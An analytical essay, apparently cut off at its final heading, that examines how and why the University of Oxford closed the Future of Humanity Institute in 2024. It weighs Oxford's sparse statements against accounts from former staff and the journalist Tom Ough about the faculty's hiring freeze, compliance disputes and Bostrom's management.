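# Oxford University's Account of Closing the Future of Humanity Institute

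## The institute and how it was closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied large-scale questions about humanity's future. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and remained its director until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which administered its staff contracts and grants. Oxford explained the closure in a few sentences. Almost every detailed account of the institute's last years comes from former FHI staff, who mostly blame the faculty's bureaucracy for the closure, or from a journalist who interviewed them.

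The institute's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who in 2005 gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers besides himself, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's own history. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, arrived in January 2006 and stayed to the end, so he writes as a witness and an interested party.

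The group first worked on the ethics of human enhancement. It then turned to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. From about 2011 it turned to the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. Two of its books reached a wide audience: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI more capable than people, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on existential risk in general.

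Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who work to prevent catastrophes, that FHI eventually outgrew the faculty that housed it and employed many more people from other disciplines than from philosophy. Researchers had to accept temporary contracts, usually of two or three years. Sandberg presents this as a deliberate choice. He writes that dismissing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates, and it offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. This mattered after 2020, because a centre staffed on short contracts shrinks by itself once it can no longer hire.

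### What the host faculty controlled

FHI could not employ anyone or bank a grant on its own authority. It depended on the faculty for both, and the faculty answers to two higher levels of the university.

Council is Oxford's executive body. According to the university's governance pages, it makes decisions about the university or delegates them, subject to the powers of Congregation, an assembly of just over 5,000 academics and senior staff. Four academic divisions sit below Council. One of them, Humanities, contains Philosophy, eight other faculties and the Ruskin School of Art. Council leaves day-to-day decisions on matters such as finance and planning to the divisions, according to the university's *Governance and finance* page.

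The division of labour between a division and its faculties is more exact. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002*, the board of each division has general responsibility for budgets, space and staffing, while the faculties run these things from day to day within the budgets that the board delegates to them. The board approves the academic appointments and reappointments that faculties make. It also oversees fundraising and relations with outside funders, and reviews individual faculties from time to time. If someone proposes to reorganise the faculties, the board considers the plan and makes a recommendation to Council. (Council has amended these regulations dozens of times, most recently in May 2026, and the wording in force in 2020 may have differed in detail.)

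In this scheme, FHI was a research centre within the Philosophy faculty. The head of the Humanities Division chairs the Humanities board. The chair and vice-chair of the Philosophy board have seats on it by right, but the director of a centre within the faculty does not. However large FHI grew, it ordinarily dealt with the division through the people who headed the faculty.

Hiring worked the same way. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in 2005, and Sandberg recalls that academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and had to be able to understand a candidate's work. The salary of anyone they chose then had to fit Oxford's pay scales. In the one department whose procedure is public, the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, recruitment formally starts with the department. Under *Managing Awarded Grants*, a researcher who wants to fill a new post begins with a departmental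 request form.

Grants involve more offices. In another medical department, the Nuffield Department of Clinical Neurosciences, a researcher who wins an award forwards the paperwork to the department's grants team, which works with two central offices, Research Services and Research Accounts. Research Services signs the acceptance letter if the funder requires one, the offices review or negotiate any contract, and the researcher can spend the money only after the award has an account code. The central university also has a Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding, which the University of Oxford (2024) includes in its chart of committees. Philosophy's procedure may differ, but Sandberg describes a similar one. He says the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, but FHI could not spend it until the money reached an account within the faculty. If he is right, the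 faculty could delay money after the central university had agreed to take it.

### From expansion to closure

FHI's funding was modest for its first decade. According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of it up to 2016 came from the Martin School, the Oxford body that distributed James Martin's gift, and the rest was split evenly between the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors. Funding grew after *Superintelligence* was published. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and the European Research Council awarded a grant of €2 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million. This foundation has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

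The same foundation made a much larger gift in October 2018. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described it as the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The £13.3 million was a maximum. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff, so much of the gift's value depended on FHI's ability to hire.

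Allan Dafoe set up a programme on the governance of AI in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2018 FHI launched scholarships for Oxford doctoral students and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. According to Sandberg, the institute was largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff plus interns and visitors. He dates the most crowded floor plan of its old offices in Littlegate House to October 2019.

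Limits on FHI's hiring and fundraising ("the freeze") followed. FHI's closing statement (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) dates them to 2020. Ough dates them to late 2020 and says they shocked the staff. He adds that negotiation sometimes eased the hiring freeze temporarily, which may explain why Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes". A former employee who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as jtm gives dates consistent with this. They received a job offer in late 2020, started in October 2021 and believed they were among the last to join. The Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new cohort in January 2021 but could not. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant for the programme that April, but the programme had still taken on no new scholars when jtm wrote.

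Another forum user suggested to jtm that the restrictions might have been an ordinary pandemic measure, since Oxford as a whole had paused hiring when Covid struck. jtm replied that the Global Priorities Institute, a second research centre in the same faculty with some of the same funders, kept recruiting long after FHI had stopped. jtm admitted to knowing little beyond what colleagues said and a few emails from the university, but an ordinary employee can see whether another institute in the faculty is hiring. The comparison makes a general freeze an unlikely explanation for restrictions that lasted into 2022.

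In 2021, during the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits. Dafoe's team left the university the same year and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some of FHI's later fall in numbers therefore came from losing this one large group, although Sandberg blames that departure, too, on restrictions from the faculty's administrators.

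According to jtm, the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. jtm never heard the result, but an email from the faculty gave jtm the impression that the review concerned only FHI. Someone else, commenting on the forum post *FHI has shut down yesterday*, recalled being consulted, before the 2023 controversies over Bostrom, for a review of the institute's position within Oxford and its options. The two may be describing the same review.

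By then FHI was shrinking. It lost the ability to update its own website in 2022. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles, left that June, and Ough reports that the headcount had fallen back to what it was when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a seconded administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had promised large sums to causes like FHI's, but his businesses collapsed in November 2022. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he returned to work that August.

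During these years, senior staff considered several ways to change FHI's situation. One was to keep it in the Faculty of Philosophy, with Bostrom in charge of research and a chief executive running everything else. The others were to join one of Oxford's self-governing colleges, leave the university, or transfer to Physics, which belongs to a different division. The discussions with Physics got as far as the faculty there. Ough writes that staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name and suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but he gives no evidence for that suspicion.

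According to the closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg writes that the faculty announced this decision, but not everyone heard about it, or at least not that the institute itself would close. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk in Trajan House to say that FHI was closing and he would have to give his computer back. Bostrom was writing in the Alps at the time.

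Oxford's online repository lists the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as the publisher of Sandberg's history and 12 April 2024 as the deposit date. The institute closed four days later. The remaining staff held a farewell at a pub, and afterwards Toby Ord replaced FHI's website with the closing statement.

### Who imposed the freeze

The closing statement, Sandberg's history and the Oxford Times (2024) all attribute the hiring freeze to the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough attributes it to the university, in both the article and the book. The three sources that name the faculty are not fully independent, because the closing statement and Sandberg's history use the same sentence about the freeze, and the newspaper cited Sandberg.

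Ough may not have meant to contradict them. The faculty is part of the university, and he uses the two words interchangeably in the passage that follows. So does jtm, who traces the trouble to a breakdown of relations with the philosophers and then writes that "the University disallowed" hiring. Sandberg more consistently blames the faculty for the freeze, for the large part of the 2018 gift that FHI never spent, and for the restrictions that drove out the AI governance team. jtm also cites a resignation letter that a senior colleague circulated in August 2021, blaming FHI's inability to hire or raise funds on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty". The letter dates from the time of the freeze, so it is better evidence than recollections from 2024, but it doesn't identify which body ordered the freeze.

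Under Oxford's rules, the faculty's leaders could have imposed the freeze alone, with the Humanities division's approval, or on its instructions. The faculty handled routine staffing, but the division's board approves academic appointments and oversees fundraising, so the division had a say in two matters the freeze covered. When former staff refer to "the Faculty", they presumably mean the faculty board, its chair or its administrators, because under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 18 of 2002* a faculty as a body of members makes proposals and gives advice to its own board or to the division. At some point the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor, the university's senior officer, for more autonomy, so FHI's staff evidently thought someone above the faculty could overrule it.

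There is no known minute, letter or order imposing the freeze. The faculty is more likely to have imposed it, since most of the people who worked under the freeze attribute it to the faculty. But they are all on one side of the dispute, and none of them describes seeing the decision made.

It is also unclear who closed the institute. FHI's closing statement attributes the non-renewal of contracts to the faculty but does not attribute the closure that followed to anyone. The Oxford Times reported that the faculty shut the institute down. The university described the decision as Oxford University's own in a statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which a contributor reproduced in the discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. The university's statement should count for more on this point than a newspaper's paraphrase, although the proposal may well have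 come from the faculty. None of these accounts identifies the committee or official who made the decision.

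## What Oxford said about the closure

Oxford gave the press two statements about the closure, neither longer than three sentences. Only one included a reason. Bostrom says the university gave him another reason.

### The two statements

The university told Daily Nous that it had "taken the difficult decision" to close FHI, which it described as a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy. It said the institute had made an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity, and thanked the research team. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue working in this "emerging field". A spokesperson gave nearly the same statement to Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, whose article *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* does not include the sentence about researchers elsewhere. The newspaper may have trimmed it.

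The Oxford Times printed a different statement, also from a spokesperson, which began, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". The university called this part of its governance processes and said the decision to close FHI followed "such consideration". It also acknowledged the institute's important contribution and repeated the prediction about researchers elsewhere.

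Ough sent the university detailed questions for his 2024 article and received this "best structures" statement in reply. He calls it the same vague statement that Oxford released when FHI closed. He is right that it wasn't new, since the Oxford Times had printed it months earlier, but he doesn't mention that Oxford had also released the "difficult decision" statement.

The "difficult decision" statement was probably the earlier of the two. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) is dated 18 April, two days after the closure, although the blog may have added the university's reply later. Cherwell's article describes the scandal over Bostrom's email as 15 months old, which also suggests April. The Oxford Times article quotes a comment that Bostrom gave to the Guardian about the closure, so it came after the Guardian's report. The first version of that report had no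 reply from Oxford, but Quantum Zeitgeist's *Elon Musk-Backed Oxford Institute Closes After 19 Years*, a technology news site's summary of the report, includes the "best structures" text. From this second-hand evidence, Oxford seems to have replied after the report first appeared, and the Guardian may have been the first to receive this wording. It is not clear why the wording changed, but journalists may have asked for a reason and the press office supplied one.

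The two statements differ on who made the decision. In the "difficult decision" statement, Oxford said the university made it. In the "best structures" statement, Oxford said "the decision was made", indicating only that this happened somewhere within the university's governance. Oxford mentioned the Faculty of Philosophy only in the "difficult decision" statement, and only as FHI's home.

In its closing notice, by contrast, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and early coverage relied heavily on that notice. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* quoted it at length, and Daily Nous inferred that the closure "appears to be the result of decisions by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy". Oxford answered in the university's name and so avoided saying what part the faculty had played.

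Oxford did not criticise FHI's research or conduct in either statement. It also did not mention the freeze, the contracts, the institute's finances or Bostrom. The praise is weak evidence that Oxford was content with FHI, since universities usually say something kind about a centre they are closing. But the praise makes it harder for Oxford to claim later that it closed FHI because the research had no value.

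The prediction about researchers elsewhere is easier to check, at least for FHI's own staff. When Ough wrote his 2024 article, Toby Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By the time of Ough's 2025 book, Ord and Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, had joined Forethought, an Oxford-based non-profit not affiliated with the university. Sandberg had joined a new research centre in Stockholm, and Bostrom said he had had his "fill of academia". Other Oxford researchers could still make the prediction true, but several of FHI's best-known staff took their work outside the university.

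### What "structures" leaves open

The only reason Oxford gave in either statement was that it had considered the best structures for its research. A research centre can belong to a faculty, join a college or become an institute in its own right, so a university that moves or closes one is making a decision about structure, whatever its motive. Daily Nous suggested several possible reasons for the freeze, including personnel problems, administrative problems, changed funding priorities and dissatisfaction with FHI's research. Oxford could truthfully have issued the same statement if any of these had been its motive.

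Oxford made two claims in its statement that documents could confirm or refute: that someone considered FHI's place in the university before closing it, and that this was part of a regular process. The faculty's review in early 2022 may have been part of that process, but it took place about two years before the closure and apparently concerned only FHI, which would be odd for a routine review.

Minutes of the Philosophy or Humanities boards might show which options the boards weighed and who proposed closure. Anyone can request them from Oxford under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, although the Act has exemptions for personal data and some internal deliberations.

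At about the same time, Oxford found a different structure for the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had also been in the Faculty of Philosophy, for two decades. Ursula Coope reports in the faculty's magazine, *Oxford Philosophy 2024* (2024), that a large donation from the Uehiro Foundation would endow the centre, which would become an institute in its own right alongside the faculty in the Humanities Division. A centre could therefore leave the faculty and remain part of the university, at least if a donor was willing to endow it.

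FHI had generous donors too, but the large gifts it is known for were time-limited grants for research and staff. An endowment can pay for a centre's administration indefinitely, which would make independence much easier for the university to accept. FHI could hardly have sought one while its fundraising was frozen, unless the faculty had agreed to an exception. It is unknown whether Oxford ever considered this arrangement for FHI. If it did, the papers would explain much of why it chose closure.

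### The reason Oxford gave Bostrom

Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This presumably means administrators did not have enough time to handle the institute's contracts, grants and accounts. Bostrom says he also asked the university whether his 1996 email had anything to do with the decision, and was told it had not. Ough does not report who gave Bostrom these answers or whether they were in writing.

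As FHI's director, Bostrom was in a good position to know what the university had told him, though he has an interest in the answer about the email. He is more credible on the bandwidth explanation, because his own explanation was harsher. He told Ough that he should have "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures arrived "to throw sand into the gears", which is an accusation of deliberate obstruction. He had little motive to invent a more innocent explanation, such as a shortage of administrative time, so Oxford probably did tell him something of the kind.

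It is harder to say whether a shortage of capacity was the real reason, because it would explain the freeze better than the closure. At its largest, FHI would have been a lot for a philosophy faculty's office to administer. But by the time of the closure it had been shrinking for years and had no obvious way to grow again, so Oxford was in effect saying that it could not manage an institute much smaller than the one it had managed in 2019.

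The shortage of bandwidth was probably in part a result of the restrictions. FHI had also lost administrators, so more of the remaining work may have fallen on the faculty. The freeze limited FHI's ability to replace them, though the money Sandberg says was left from the 2018 gift might have paid for replacements, if the donor's terms allowed it.

A later announcement also seems hard to reconcile with Oxford's explanation. In his 2025 book, Ough reports that within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, to be housed in the Faculty of Philosophy. The university promised "big-picture thinking about a future of AI that enhances human flourishing". Ough assumes, without giving evidence, that Oxford intended the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more deference to classical philosophy.

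Even without it, the announcement suggests that the faculty had room for another research group on a related subject. The comparison is loose, because a new lab may start with only a few people and bring money for its own administration. But if the faculty could take on the lab, "operational bandwidth" is best understood as a judgement that running FHI in particular took more effort than Oxford was willing to give it. It remains unclear whether FHI was unusually hard to run or the faculty had stopped wanting to run it.

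Ough adds that Oxford "has not contradicted this account". He wrote this in November 2024 and repeated it in the book the following year, so the university had some months to object. This is slight evidence that Bostrom reported the conversation accurately, since a press office might correct an invented official reason.

Oxford's silence on the bandwidth explanation isn't evidence that it was true. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a standard statement, which would leave accurate and inaccurate claims alike uncorrected. If silence confirmed the bandwidth explanation, it would also confirm the staff's suspicion, also reported in Ough's article, that the faculty sabotaged the move to Physics. Similarly, Bostrom's report of a private denial about the email doesn't become a public denial because Oxford left it uncorrected.

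### Who declined to comment

Ough also asked Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, for an interview, but Timpson declined to comment. Two academics from outside FHI talked to Ough, one from another department and one with links to the Faculty of Philosophy. He does not name them, and neither spoke for the university.

FHI's own staff had found it just as hard to get answers. While Bostrom, the director, was suspended in 2023, they asked the university to clarify the institute's position. Ough heard that the university refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. The university had meanwhile forbidden Bostrom to contact his colleagues. Ough does not say who told him this, but it was probably someone on the FHI side.

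Employers often have ordinary reasons to say little in such cases. The ones that follow are general considerations, and Oxford has not offered any of them as its own explanation:

- By the end FHI had so few staff that a comment on anyone's conduct or performance could have pointed to an identifiable person. Data protection law and the confidentiality of personnel matters both discourage such comments.
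- In British employment law, an employer that lets a fixed-term contract expire without renewing it has dismissed the employee. A public explanation could then become evidence in a dispute.
- A university may not want to argue in public with a donor that also funds its other research.
- Press offices like to use one agreed text, because two officials who explain a decision separately may contradict each other.

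These considerations could explain why Oxford would not discuss Bostrom or individual contracts. They explain less well why it said nothing about the purpose of the freeze or about whether it considered making FHI independent, since it could have addressed both without discussing any particular employee.

Timpson's refusal matters mostly for understanding the freeze, because he was chair from before it began until autumn 2022. Coope, a professor of ancient philosophy, then succeeded him. Bostrom's suspension, the decision not to renew the remaining contracts and the closure itself all happened during her term. She was better placed than Timpson to explain the faculty's part in the closure, but Ough mentions approaching only Timpson.

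The change of chair also makes it harder to attribute the closure to one person. FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened after Timpson took over, but the faculty ended the last contracts under his successor, Coope. She may have inherited a dispute that could no longer be resolved, or she and her colleagues may have reached the same view of FHI independently.

Coope's welcome in *Oxford Philosophy 2024* doesn't mention the closure, even though the magazine covers the academic year 2023–24, in which FHI closed. Coope writes about new appointments, a series of lectures on Indian philosophy, and the retirement of a philosophy editor at Oxford University Press. She praises a conference that Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI held in Athens in June 2024, thanks the Uehiro Foundation, and wishes the departing Uehiro Centre well.

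She does not mention FHI or Bostrom, and neither does anyone else in the issue. The news pages include a long report on the Athens conference, which more than 440 people attended, including the Greek prime minister. The issue also has articles on war, hypocrisy and mental illness, an obituary of a former tutor and notices of new books.

Coope's omission of FHI's closure is poor evidence of why Oxford closed the institute. She reported the Uehiro Centre's departure from the faculty, so she could have reported the closure too, and leaving it out suggests that the faculty did not want to draw attention to FHI. But magazines like this mostly carry good news, and the Uehiro Centre was leaving with a large gift. An editor could have left FHI out simply to avoid reopening a painful dispute.

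## Administration, compliance and a clash of cultures

Most of the public detail about FHI's dispute with the faculty comes from one journalist, Ough, who published an article in the magazine Asterisk in November 2024 and expanded it into a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). At least nine former members of the institute, including Bostrom and Sandberg, spoke to him on the record, and others spoke anonymously. He got very little from the other side, since neither Timpson nor the university answered his questions. An anonymous academic with links to the faculty did speak to him, but compared FHI to a special forces team "killed by paperwork", which is close to FHI's own view.

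Ough clearly likes FHI, whose office he first visited as a young reporter in 2015, and Bostrom now reproduces the chapter on his website. But Ough also reports complaints about FHI, often from people who had worked there. These are the most credible parts of his account because his sources had little reason to invent them. Neither Ough nor Sandberg quotes a named member of the faculty in reply to FHI's accusations, and the other main accounts of the closure contain no such reply. Readers therefore have to reconstruct the faculty's case largely from what FHI's own people concede.

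### Breaking small rules

The offences Ough lists are minor, as he says. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Someone also told him that FHI had bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgotten to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the continuing monthly charges. Ough calls this incident representative in the article but leaves it out of the book.

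Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a better witness to the harm such habits did. He dealt with the faculty on FHI's behalf for four years from 2011, and also became the founding executive director of a similar centre in Cambridge. Ough quotes his remark that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that when he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. He started meeting the man once a month, and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed a process it had been skipping or told someone who needed to know. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI, once on Easter Monday, when a researcher's wife was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

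According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's neglect of procedure had made a lot of extra work for this administrator. That is better evidence for the compliance explanation than the SIM card is. Somebody in the faculty office has to chase each missing form, however trivial, and an institute that grows to 40 people can produce a lot of them. The extra work would also fit the lack of "operational bandwidth" that Oxford later gave Bostrom as its reason.

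One former colleague described Bostrom himself differently, telling Ough that he was "an extreme stickler for rules". Ough reports this remark while describing how the university barred Bostrom in 2023 from contacting his staff. The two descriptions are compatible, because a person can strictly obey a formal order and still neglect routine paperwork.

Even so, these faults alone could hardly justify the freeze. A university can deal with Gmail use and missing risk assessments by warning staff or refusing to reimburse them. Stopping an institute from hiring and raising money does not make its existing staff complete their paperwork. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell called the fundraising freeze "extremely unusual" and wondered whether Oxford had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics.

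The timing is also hard to explain, because on Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence FHI was already careless about procedure in 2011, nine years before the freeze. Either the institute's growth made an old nuisance intolerable, or something more serious happened that nobody has made public. The second possibility deserves some weight because Sandberg admits, without giving examples, that FHI several times made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of the university.

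### An institute too big for its host

In the same forum discussion of Sandberg's report, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he would expect Bostrom's handling of the faculty to be the biggest cause of the eventual outcome. He called Bostrom's handling "garden variety incompetence", a phrase another commenter had suggested as an explanation for Oxford's behaviour. He based this expectation on his own years at FHI, which ended well before the freeze, and didn't claim to know what happened in 2020.

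Ough writes that, by all accounts, Bostrom spent little time maintaining relations with the faculty. He came in during the afternoon and worked into the night. Tanya Singh, at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. He also tried to protect his researchers from distraction and did not require them to teach. This suited the research, but it probably also meant that few of the faculty's philosophers knew FHI's staff as colleagues.

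This distance mattered less while the institute was small. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal blog post, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where colourful fish can hide. FHI "grew too big for its hole", and then had to either remain exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. He thinks an organisation has to expand its relationships with those around it as it grows.

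This explanation fits the dates better than compliance does, because the freeze came soon after FHI's biggest grants and its peak in staff. It also doesn't depend on anyone having acted in bad faith. A philosophy faculty might reasonably hesitate to answer for an organisation that was bigger than itself and whose director seldom talked to the faculty.

FHI's staff had expected trouble. One of them told Ough about a 2019 brainstorming session on threats to the institute's survival, in which people added ideas to a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and this person says the suggestions included the hiring freeze, about a year before it began. Perhaps somebody guessed well, some restrictions already existed, or the witness has confused the dates. In any case, the staff knew about the friction, although they were shocked by how far the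 faculty went. The witness joked that the document had little effect afterwards.

The most detailed criticism from inside FHI came in August 2021, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He showed his resignation letter to Ough, who describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over FHI's relationship with the university. He wrote that the institute had suffered as a result.

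This is almost certainly the resignation letter that jtm quoted. Together, the two reports clarify Cotton-Barratt's argument that the bad relationship led to the freeze and that Bostrom's management was partly responsible for the bad relationship. Cotton-Barratt is one of the strongest witnesses for the view that FHI contributed to its own troubles, because he wrote this while the freeze was in force, to colleagues who could have contradicted him, and he still says that Bostrom did "a great job building FHI".

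Cotton-Barratt had sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of its allies, but someone else passed it on and it reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter may have made the faculty less willing to relax the freeze, since anyone there who thought FHI badly run could now cite one of its own senior researchers. It can't have caused the freeze, which was already several months old.

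FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by appealing to the vice-chancellor through Open Philanthropy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". That reaction is understandable, because the university could have taken the appeal as a donor using its money to interfere in internal management. Ough doesn't say who at Oxford objected or how the vice-chancellor replied.

The rescue plans would have dealt with different parts of the problem. A chief executive could have taken on the work that Cotton-Barratt said Bostrom neglected, but the faculty would still have controlled contracts and grants. A college might have been a more sympathetic host. Leaving Oxford would have ended the dispute, as it did for Dafoe's team. The faculty was one obstacle to leaving, and the staff's own attachment to the Oxford name was another.

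A transfer to Physics was particularly attractive because most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible for FHI to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. Staff suspect that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the transfer, but this is unproven. Nobody from Physics has given an account of the talks, and Physics may simply have decided against the transfer.

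The suspicion that the philosophers obstructed the move is also hard to reconcile with the idea that FHI was too much work, since a faculty that wanted to be rid of a burden should have been glad to see another faculty take it. If they did obstruct the move, they must have had some other reason, such as a disagreement over FHI's money or a wish to see the institute closed rather than moved. There is little point in choosing between these reasons without evidence that they obstructed it.

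### Papers and "cool ideas"

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers that appeared in prestigious journals and were cited by other academics, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

FHI had once done well by the faculty's standard. In its early years, when money was short, its members felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, and some of this research served mainly to satisfy funders. According to Sandberg, between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and five books, with a tiny staff. Later donors attached fewer conditions, so FHI could grow and stop competing for the recognition that philosophers value. Sandberg lists "the normal academic game" among the things it cared little about.

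The faculty and FHI also had different ideas about hiring. As Bostrom described it to Ough, the faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hires a replacement to teach the same subject. FHI wanted to recruit quickly for subjects that might change within a few years. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the institute lost at least one new hire because the faculty was so slow. Sandberg complains that the insistence on conventional academic backgrounds in practice blocked some candidates from under-represented groups.

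Bostrom was a party to the quarrel, and his picture is a caricature. It describes permanent teaching posts, and a faculty that may employ someone for 40 years has good reason to choose slowly. FHI's posts were temporary, and the faculty had let it fill dozens of them before 2020. The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which Ough calls "less zany" and "more academically legible", so it could accommodate research on similar questions in a more conventional form.

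There is some second-hand evidence that the philosophers thought little of FHI. An academic in another department told Ough that he or she had that impression. Even if it was accurate, low regard doesn't explain why the faculty acted when it did, because the difference Bowerman describes already existed when he left, three years before the freeze. Low regard may better explain the faculty's lack of patience. Academics will put up with a troublesome colleague whose work they admire, but FHI had stopped producing much of the work that this faculty was likely to admire.

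### The insiders' account

Sandberg and Bostrom, both former staff, blame the faculty. Sandberg writes that "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" affected FHI's final years, because a flexible, fast-moving institute could not function under rigid rules and slow decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" followed by "death by bureaucracy". He therefore treats the paperwork and the clash of cultures as parts of one process.

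Their best-known example is a small grant that FHI could not spend until it reached a faculty account. Getting it there took 308 emails, which FHI's staff jokingly turned into a unit of work called "the Oxford". Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, confirmed in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report that the emails were his and the number was not exaggerated. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 26 hours.

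Flynn has first-hand knowledge, and his figure is exact enough to believe. But neither he nor Sandberg identifies the grant, dates it or explains what the emails were about. Some emails may have gone to the funder or to central offices, and others may have been needed because FHI had skipped a step, as Ó hÉigeartaigh says it often did. A single grant, probably chosen because it was handled so badly, also can't show how long the faculty usually took.

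Several colleagues say Singh worked 21- or 22-hour days, and Flynn, who was there, insists that this is literally true. He admires her for it but warns others against imitating her, because he says such sacrifices had terrible consequences for people's health and families. Ó hÉigeartaigh says FHI praised people for working absurd hours instead of fixing a dysfunctional system, and that its administrative load "was not just about the faculty". Flynn still concludes that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

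The most damaging delay may have been to a forecasting project. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit and other FHI researchers set up a group that advised several governments and ran a website that, according to Sandberg, had 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend the group's forecasts to warn of second waves, but the expansion never happened. According to Ough's article, philanthropic money was available, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

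Jan Kulveit had given a fuller explanation two years earlier in *How we failed* (2022), written with Gavin Leech. He says that in June 2020 the project needed between $100,000 and $500,000, and he believed it could have warned Western countries of future waves about three months ahead. A large funder from outside effective altruism agreed to help, but Oxford could not take the money in a way that would let the team contract skilled forecasters in time. The team then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder couldn't give to a charity it had not vetted, and vetting one would have taken too long and cost too much for a gift of $100,000. No effective altruist funder stepped in.

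Oxford was the first obstacle, but the project failed because several organisations were inflexible or unwilling. It failed some months before the freeze, when Oxford was applying what seem to have been its ordinary procedures. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, a criticism that isn't specific to Oxford. His case is good evidence that Oxford was poorly suited to urgent work, but it doesn't support the idea that the faculty was trying to harm FHI.

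Some insiders concede that FHI made mistakes. In a section headed "Where we failed", Sandberg says FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty. He also thinks it kept the informal structure of a small group for too long and "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully. These admissions carry weight because he makes them in the same report as the complaint about suffocation.

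Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, is harsher, telling Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership overrode signs of trouble at FHI. Stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher, she said, but not in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment. Cremer also thinks much of FHI's research was poor, but her criticism of how Bostrom ran the institute is much the same as that of Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who admire what he built.

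At the farewell in the pub, Toby Ord said that the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. If he was right, FHI might have closed even if it had got on better with the administrators or found a new host. Ough does not report which causes Ord had in mind, and Ord may have wanted to console people, since he was giving a eulogy. But he stayed at FHI until the end, and he evidently didn't think that administrative problems were the only cause.

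### Was the freeze meant to throttle FHI?

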